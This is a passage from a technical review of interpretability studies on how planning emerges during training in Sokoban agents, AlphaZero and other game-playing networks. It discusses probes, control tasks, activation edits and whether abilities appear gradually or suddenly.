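A large enough probe, given activations from the whole board, could learn to solve easy levels itself, and its score would then reflect its own ability rather than the network's. The small probes that Bush and colleagues used are unlikely to do this. Enlarging them to take in up to 7×7 squares of the network's memory hardly raised their scores, while it raised the scores of probes on the raw board much more.

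A probe might also use features that only accompany a plan. If a network marks every box that has an empty target on its right, a probe can predict that the box will go right and usually be correct, even if the network looks no further ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe on the whole memory grid explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the value head's output, but they suspect it was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost determines the reward. Probes on single squares did worse, and their outputs showed no sign of separate values for rival plans.

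### What the controls rule out

Researchers use three controls to judge a probe's score.

| Control | What a low score on the control rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe on the raw input | The probe computes the answer from the input | The network's layers mix information usefully without having learned to plan |
| The same probe on an untrained network | The network's design alone makes the answer easy to read | Training produced helpful features that are not a plan |
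| A control task, with arbitrary labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels | The probe reads features that accompany the plan |

A control task assigns arbitrary labels by a fixed rule, such as a randomly chosen direction for each pattern of walls around a square. These labels are of no use to the network, so a probe that learns them well must do so through its own flexibility.

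The untrained network matters most for dating when planning began, because any rise in a probe's score should be measured from its score there. Hammersborg and Strümke could detect mate threats with a probe in their 6×6 chess network before training it. If they hadn't tested the untrained network, they might have concluded that it learned about mate very early in training.

None of the controls shows that a network uses the information a probe decodes. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74.2%. But when they edited the agent's memory to represent a different box as the next one, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5% of cases.

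### Editing channels instead of probe directions

A failed edit does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the edit may have missed the place where the network stores it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares the earlier edits made through probes with edits that write different moves directly into the channels that hold the plan.

| What the researchers edited | Success through channels | Success through a probe |
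|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

They conclude that the probes combine channels that affect behaviour with others that are only correlated with those channels. A probe may therefore predict moves very well even though editing along its direction is a poor way to change them. For example, if a probe gives a weight of 0.6 to a plan channel and 0.8 to a correlated one, an edit of length 1 in the probe's direction raises the plan channel by only 0.6 and also shifts the correlated one by 0.8.

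The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table. The probe scores are identical to those in the earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which used hard levels, so the researchers apparently reused them instead of repeating the test on the same moves. The gap for boxes is small enough that chance could explain much of it, given margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points.

The gap for agent movement is too large for that. If anything, the 20.7% figure overstates the probe's success, because an edit counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked. A single direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, and three independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 20% of the time.

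Even the channels score only 53.2% for agent movement. The researchers explain that these channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. If the agent was pushing a box in 40% of the sampled moves, for instance, the edits would have worked in about 89% of the remaining moves. The same limit presumably applied to the probe, so it doesn't explain why the probe did so much worse.

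The highest scores in the study, 98.9% and 99.7%, come from editing the channels that hold only the next action. Every network that acts must represent its next action somewhere, even if it relies entirely on heuristics. A successful intervention therefore shows that the network uses the edited representation, but it shows planning only if editing a later part of the route changes the present move. The box and agent edits of Taufeeque and colleagues don't meet this condition, because they changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood. The corridor and shortcut edits of Bush and colleagues come closer to meeting it.

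### How one process can seem to have three starting dates

Suppose researchers ran all the tests on an agent at four points in its training and got the results below, which are invented. The second column shows the difference from an untrained network, and the third shows the difference from random edits.

| Training steps | Probe's F1 score | Edits that change the present move | Extra levels solved with thinking steps |
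|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | +0.20 | +1 point | 0 |
| 20 million | +0.45 | +25 points | 0 |
| 40 million | +0.60 | +60 points | 4 points |

If the plan were decodable by 10 million steps, guided behaviour by 20 million and let the agent benefit from thinking by 40 million, this order would support the view that planning was assembled gradually. The support would be stronger if the agent's ordinary score also improved at each stage, because training would then have had something to reward.

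A network could form a plan before using it to choose moves. Training strengthens only what affects the network's outputs, but these include the value head's prediction of reward as well as the policy head's choice of move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* suggests that the DRC estimates future reward by counting active squares in the path channels. A rough route could therefore improve this estimate first, and the policy head could learn to follow the route later. Researchers could check this by measuring whether edits at 10 million steps change the predicted value but not the move.

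If thinking steps instead helped before any plan was decodable, the benefit might come from something other than planning, or the probe might be failing to detect a plan. If all three measures jumped between two closely spaced checkpoints, the parts of planning might be useful only in combination.

The method partly determines the order in the table. An edit that uses the probe's direction can't work reliably until the probe has found a good direction, so the test will rarely show the network using a representation before the probe can decode it.

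The measures also differ in precision. If an effect grows steadily, researchers will first notice it at about

start + duration × (smallest detectable effect / final effect).

Suppose all three effects grow steadily from 10 million to 40 million steps, reaching the values in the last row of the table. If the tests can detect a rise of 0.02 in F1, 5 points in successful edits and 2.7 points in levels solved, the effects will seem to begin at 11, 12.5 and 30 million steps. The 2.7-point threshold is realistic for a test on 1,000 levels when the agent solves about a tenth of them. With 50,000 levels, the threshold would fall to about 0.4 points, and the benefit of thinking would seem to begin at 13 million steps.

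A fairer comparison would use the step at which each measure reaches half its final value, which in this example is 25 million for all three.

### Training a new probe or keeping an old one

Bush and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint, which accounts for changes in the labels as the agent's behaviour changes and for any change in how the network stores its plan. But each new probe can use whichever features predict best at that checkpoint. The scores could therefore rise smoothly while the probes switched from detecting which boxes stand beside targets to decoding a complete route, and the curve would not show this switch, which is the most important change.

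Applying the finished network's probe to earlier checkpoints avoids this switch but creates a different problem. Suppose the plan always has the same strength, but the direction representing it turns during training. If the direction at an earlier checkpoint differs from the final one by an angle *θ*, the final probe picks up only cos *θ* of the signal. At 60 degrees it picks up half, and at 90 degrees it picks up nothing. Researchers could then date the plan to when its representation settled, long after the network had begun to use it. The history of the winner-takes-all weights has a similar weakness, because it appears to follow channels identified in the finished network.

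Keeping the labels fixed also causes a problem. Taufeeque and colleagues have published the shortest solutions they computed for Boxoban levels, and researchers could use these to label every checkpoint. But an early checkpoint that consistently planned a bad route would then seem to have no plan, because its route wouldn't match the labels.

Running both a new probe and the final probe at an early checkpoint would help show when planning began. If only the new probe did well, the network might already contain a plan in another form. Intervening along each probe's direction would then test whether either form affected behaviour.

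### What the published training histories measure

The studies that follow networks through training rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Study | What it tracked | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Decodable plans, their refinement and the benefit of thinking | Probes and behaviour |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | The planning effect | Behaviour |
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Winner-takes-all connections | Weights |
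| McGrath and colleagues | Chess concepts, piece values and openings | Probes and network outputs |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Chess concepts on small boards | Probes |
| Lovering and colleagues | Hex patterns | Probes and behaviour |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Maps of mazes and performance | Probes and behaviour |

None of these histories includes causal interventions repeated at every checkpoint. All three Sokoban papers report interventions only on fully trained networks, and the activation patching in Leela had the same limit.

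### An experiment to date the use of a plan

A suitable test would be to mark the mouth of the small level's corridor as part of the agent's route at every checkpoint, and measure how much less likely the agent becomes to push the nearby box into it. Because the edit concerns a later step, a drop in the chance of making that push now would require at least look-ahead.

Bush and colleagues required the agent to solve the level. That test would not work early in training, because an agent might avoid the fatal push but then fail for other reasons. Measuring the change in the log odds of the push would detect a weak effect much sooner.

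The levels and the edited squares should stay the same throughout, but the size of the edit should not. Bush and colleagues found that weak edits have little effect and that very strong ones disrupt the agent. Activations may also grow during training, so an edit of fixed size could be overwhelming at one checkpoint and negligible at another. Researchers could instead use

*g*(new) = *g* + *s* · *σ*(*t*) · *w*(*t*),

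where *w*(*t*) is the probe's direction at checkpoint *t*, scaled to length 1, and *σ*(*t*) is the standard deviation of the activations along it. If *σ* is 0.2 early and 0.8 late, an edit with *s* = 2 has a length of 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 1.6 at the late one. Testing several values of *s* would show whether the date depends on the chosen strength.

The effect to plot would be

effect(*t*) = fall in log odds with the plan's direction − average fall with random directions,

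with random edits of the same length at the same square. The experiment would need many random directions. Bush and colleagues used five, and in one of their tests the success rates had a standard deviation of 37.9 points. That leaves an uncertainty of about 17 points in the average, which would hide a small early effect. With 100 directions it would fall to about 4 points.

Comparing the edit with edits along random directions cannot rule out that it suppresses pushing in general. Researchers could test this by writing the same entry at a square that the push would not block. If the network uses the planned route, the edit should have little effect there.

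Repeating the test through path channels would reduce the dependence on probes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes an automatic method for finding these channels and applies it to four other trained networks. The method scores each channel by how often its activation is higher at a square where a given move will happen than at one where it won't, and labels the channel if the score exceeds 95%. On the main network, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7% against the researchers' hand-assigned labels. If the method were used to date when planning began, the 95% threshold could create a false jump when a channel's score rises from 94% to 96%. Editing the highest-scoring channels at every checkpoint, whether or not they pass the threshold, would avoid this.

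Researchers could run the whole test several times using FAR AI's published checkpoints from five training runs, if those checkpoints are closely spaced early in training.

### Agreement among imperfect measures

The existing histories are still useful without this experiment. Bush and colleagues describe their evidence as convergent, and agreement between measures with different weaknesses is harder to dismiss than any single result. In Sokoban, decodable plans, the benefit of thinking and the winner-takes-all weights all developed mainly within the first 70 million steps.

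This agreement is weaker evidence if the measures could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that planning was equally likely to have begun in that period or later, before considering the results, and that each result is three times as likely if it began in that period. If the errors are independent, three such results raise the probability of an early start to 27/28, or about 96%. If all three results merely follow the agent's general skill, the probability is little higher than the 75% that one result would give.

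These sources of evidence are probably only partly independent. Probe accuracy and the benefit of thinking both tend to rise as an agent becomes more competent. Measurements of the weights are more independent, because they do not depend on how predictable the agent is or how many levels it solves. But the weights come from the same training run as the planning effect reported by Taufeeque and colleagues, so the agreement between the two could be peculiar to that run. The evidence therefore supports an early start to planning in these Sokoban agents much more strongly than it supports any particular order in which the parts of planning emerged.

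## Whether the evidence shows gradual growth or sudden appearance

Most of the changes in these networks whose timing is known occur within the first few per cent of training, which makes them look sudden. The table lists every finding for which the timing, or at least the order, is known. Leela has no row because researchers have tested only its finished networks for look-ahead.

| System | Quantity measured | When it appeared | Share of the run | Checkpoints | Shape of the change |
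|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC, Bush and colleagues | Decodable plans, their refinement and the benefit of thinking | Within the first 50 million environment steps | First 20% | Every million steps | Mostly early, with small gains later |
| Sokoban DRC, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Planning effect | Strong by 70 million environment steps | 3.5% | Spacing not stated | Steep rise, then slow decline on medium levels |
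| The same DRC, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | Winner-takes-all weights | 10 to 19 million environment steps | 0.5% to 1% | Spacing not stated | Fast change of sign, slow growth in size |
| AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues | Many chess concepts | Around 32,000 weight updates | 3% | Saved every 1,000 updates | Rise over tens of thousands of updates |
| AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues | Standard openings | 25,000 to 60,000 weight updates | 2.5% to 6% | Saved every 1,000 updates | Flat, then fast |
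| Chess on a 4×5 board, Hammersborg and Strümke | Mate threats | About round 50 of 100 | 50% | Throughout the run | Later than material and threats to the queen |
| Hex agent, Lovering and colleagues | Use of familiar patterns | No step given | Unknown | About 20 in all | Search first, policy network later |
| Maze transformer, Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Map of the maze | No step given | Unknown | Spacing not stated | Fastest when performance rose most |

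Only the first three rows concern planning. The others track knowledge that look-ahead might use, such as where the walls are or whether a king is in danger.

The planning effect and the winner-takes-all weights are the easiest to compare because they come from the same network. Training is measured in environment steps for both Sokoban agents, but their inputs differ. Bush and colleagues' agent receives an 8×8 grid that labels the contents of each square, while the other receives a 10×10 image that includes the outer walls. One training run is also eight times as long as the other. Seventy million steps are 3.5% of the longer run but would be 28% of the shorter one, so it is better to compare the runs by number of steps than by share of the run.

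Each AlphaZero training step is one weight update on 4,096 positions. The longer Sokoban run used 5,120 positions per update, so its planning effect was strong after about 13,700 updates. This comparison doesn't establish that planning is quicker to learn than chess concepts, because the games differ and AlphaZero's policy learns from searches of 800 simulations per move, which provide far more information than a single reward.

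### How a slow change can look fast

A mechanism that grows gradually can seem to appear suddenly, depending on the measure. The score for the winner-takes-all weights depends mainly on their signs, so it swung from −1 to +1, its entire range, when the weights had barely moved away from zero. The weights kept growing in size over the remaining 99% of the run, to about 0.5 for a direction's support of itself and 0.2 for its suppression of the others.

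A similar distortion arises when a task counts as solved only if every move is right. Suppose that a level needs ten correct moves, that mistakes are independent and that the agent cannot repair them. If the chance of getting each move right is *p*, the chance of solving the level is *p*¹⁰. Let *p* rise steadily from 50% to 100% over 50 million steps:

| Training steps | One move right | Ten moves right in a row |
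|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20 million | 70% | 2.8% |
| 30 million | 80% | 10.7% |
| 40 million | 90% | 34.9% |
| 50 million | 100% | 100% |

The solve rate stays below 3% for the first 20 million steps and gains 65 points in the last 10 million, although the agent's accuracy per move, *p*, rises at a constant rate throughout. This happens because the solve rate is *p*¹⁰, and its slope, 10*p*⁹, increases with *p*. One more percentage point of accuracy per move adds about 0.02 points to the solve rate when *p* is 50%, and about 3.9 points when it is 90%.

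Real Sokoban distorts the curve less than this, because the agent can walk back from most wrong steps and only some pushes make the level unsolvable. To measure the distortion, researchers could sort levels by the length of their shortest solution. If any wrong move failed the level, an agent with 80% accuracy per move would solve 33% of five-move levels and 1% of twenty-move levels. If steady improvement explains the steep rise, the curves for short levels should start rising earlier and climb more gently than those for long ones.

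Total reward behaves almost exactly like the solve rate, even though the agent earns a point for each box. Between 100 million and two billion steps, the DRC of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues went from solving 47.9% of medium levels to 76.6%, and its average return rose from −0.98 to 4.52. The return therefore rose by about 19 points for each additional level solved, and placing boxes can account for at most four of those points. The rest comes from the bonus for finishing and from avoiding step penalties.

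Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a rapid transition between 10 and 19 million steps without saying how many checkpoints fall between those two points. If there are none, the change could have taken anywhere from a few updates to all 1,760 in that interval.

The scale of the time axis also affects whether growth looks gradual or sudden. For example, an ability that grows quickly at first and then levels off, following 1 − e^(−*t*/20) with *t* in millions of steps, would take 44 million steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength. On a linear plot of a two-billion-step run, this rise would fill about 2% of the width and look sudden. It would look gradual on a logarithmic axis starting at one million steps, where it would fill about 40% of the width.

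### A delay that the measure does not explain

AlphaZero's openings are a useful test of these explanations because the measure is a probability and the checkpoints are close together. At 25,000 updates, Black's four most common replies to the king's pawn opening had a combined probability of 20%, which is what an even choice among all 20 legal replies would give. Their combined probability then rose to 80%.

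Probabilities can also exaggerate a change, because they move slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in the middle. Log odds remove this effect. As the probability goes from 20% to 80%, the log odds rise from −1.39 to +1.39. If they had risen steadily from the start of training, the four replies would already have had a probability of about 44% at 25,000 updates. The actual figure was less than half that, so the preference did start late.

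The rise then took 35,000 updates, so it was not instantaneous. The delay may also have come from the training targets, because the policy head is trained to imitate a search, and that search had no sound basis for favouring these replies until the value head could evaluate the resulting positions well. This is the table's best evidence for a late start, but it concerns opening moves, which a network can choose without looking ahead.

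### The same argument about language models

Researchers had already argued over such curves in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In many of its examples, performance stays near chance up to a certain model size and then rises sharply. The paper mostly compares separate models of different sizes, whereas the game studies follow one network through training.

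Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. A small improvement on each digit can greatly raise a model's chance of getting a whole sum right, just as a small improvement on each move can greatly raise an agent's chance of making ten correct moves. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became much smoother. They also made ordinary image networks seem to acquire abilities abruptly by scoring them strictly enough. They did not claim that every sudden improvement is an illusion.

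*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) supports that caution. It compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a certain level and then improved, even with a graded score, so partial credit removes some jumps but not all.

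In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113. The network memorised its training examples early but began to answer new ones correctly only much later, and quite suddenly. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure behind the correct answers and measured it separately at each checkpoint. The procedure had been growing gradually long before the network got better at new examples. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been masking the procedure.

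The Sokoban agents could have a similar hidden history, which could be checked by measuring their path channels and kernels directly. But planning probably did not replace memorised solutions in these agents. By 70 million steps, the longer run had shown each of its 900,000 training levels only about one to three times, assuming attempts lasted 30 to 105 steps. An agent could learn general rules about corners and corridors from so few repetitions, but it could hardly memorise a separate solution to each level.

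### Whether planning can be built in steps

Hubinger and colleagues suspected that search might be hard to learn because it needs many parts in place before it improves performance. Sokoban gives some reason to doubt this. Extending a planned route from four squares to five helps on levels where the decisive conflict is five squares away. As long as the training set contains traps at many distances, each additional square brings some reward.

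The finished agent's behaviour fits gradual growth. In the corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, the thinking time the agent needed grew evenly with the length of the corridor, and its ability did not suddenly stop at any length. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, having several path channels for the same direction in different layers lets a plan cross several squares within one environment step. A network with one weak mechanism for extending routes could therefore improve by adding a second.

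A network may not need the full mechanism, even at the end of training. An automatic search for long-term path channels found five in most of the trained networks but only two in one, too few for each direction to have its own. The labels are imperfect, however, so the search may have missed some.

Bush and colleagues also ran their network on boards with the agent removed. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels it later lost them. It can evidently plan routes for boxes without planning a path for the agent, so the two abilities could have developed at different times.

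All this evidence comes from trained networks, where the other parts are already in place. Writing a single step at the corridor mouth let the trained agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, but this worked because the network could already detect the conflict and reroute the box. The same change might have no effect on a network early in training.

Some parts of the finished network are indispensable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the network solved no levels when the output gate's values were replaced with their average. Doing the same to the forget gate lowered the solve rate by only 2.66%. But a network can come to rely on something that began as a small improvement, so the indispensable parts need not have appeared together.

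Even parts that are useful only in combination can develop through gradual training. Let *a* be the strength of the connections that extend routes and *b* the strength of the competition between routes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the benefit is their product,

benefit = *a* × *b*.

Strengthening *a* then increases the benefit in proportion to *b*, and vice versa. The initial weights are random and not exactly zero. If *a* and *b* both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially together. Halfway through the time they take to reach full strength, each has reached 0.1 and the benefit is 1% of its maximum. After three-quarters of the time the benefit is 10% of its maximum, and the other 90% comes in the final quarter.

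Dependence between parts would therefore delay planning and make its benefits appear abruptly, but it would not prevent planning. The winner-takes-all weights fit this pattern somewhat, since they stayed near zero for 10 million steps and then changed quickly. But stepwise assembly predicts much the same pattern, because there are no routes to select between until the network can draw them. The paper states that the extension and winner-takes-all kernels emerged in distinct phases, which favours the stepwise account, but it gives the timing only for the winner-takes-all kernels. The steep early planning effect and the simultaneous improvement of probes and thinking fit either account.

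Stepwise assembly seems more likely, mainly because Sokoban offers so many small rewards for slightly longer plans. Bush and colleagues' corridor levels could test this directly. With 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths and 50 early checkpoints, the test would take 16,000 attempts. At each checkpoint, researchers would give the agent five thinking steps and record the probability of the fatal first push instead of an all-or-nothing score. If plans grew square by square, that probability should fall first in the two-square corridors and last in the fourteen-square ones. If the parts became useful only together, it should fall at all four lengths within a few checkpoints.

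### Planning alongside heuristics

Where both are visible, planning supplements heuristics instead of replacing them. The trained DRC still uses rules that prevent deadlocks and is still greedy by default. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the agent solved 50.2% of medium levels with the same return whether or not it had six thinking steps. The thinking steps turned failure into success on 6.9% of levels and success into failure on 2.2%.

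Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the benefit of thinking time on medium levels fades partly because the agent's heuristics improve. If they are right, the agent first learns to plan and then learns rules that make planning unnecessary in familiar situations.

Their comparison of easy and hard levels also counts against a sudden switch from rules of thumb to planning. They plotted the solve rates of many DRC and ResNet checkpoints on harder levels against those on unfiltered levels, and the points lay close to a single curve. If the DRC had switched suddenly, its solve rate on harder levels should have jumped relative to its solve rate on unfiltered ones. The plot shows no clear jump, though it could miss one very early in training, when the agent solves almost no hard levels whatever method it uses.

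Chess networks show the same mixture. AlphaZero retained information about material as it learned about king safety. On Leela's forgotten puzzles, a bias toward safe play overrides a correct line in the finished network. In Maia-3, shallow attention heads stay active at high skill settings while deeper ones contribute more.

The closest evidence that planning replaced a heuristic comes from the maze networks, where DT-Net no longer behaved like dead-end filling if it was trained on mazes with loops. But that result compares separately trained networks. To show replacement within one network, researchers would have to find the heuristic in an early checkpoint, show that it controlled the agent's moves there, and show that removing it from a later checkpoint made no difference.
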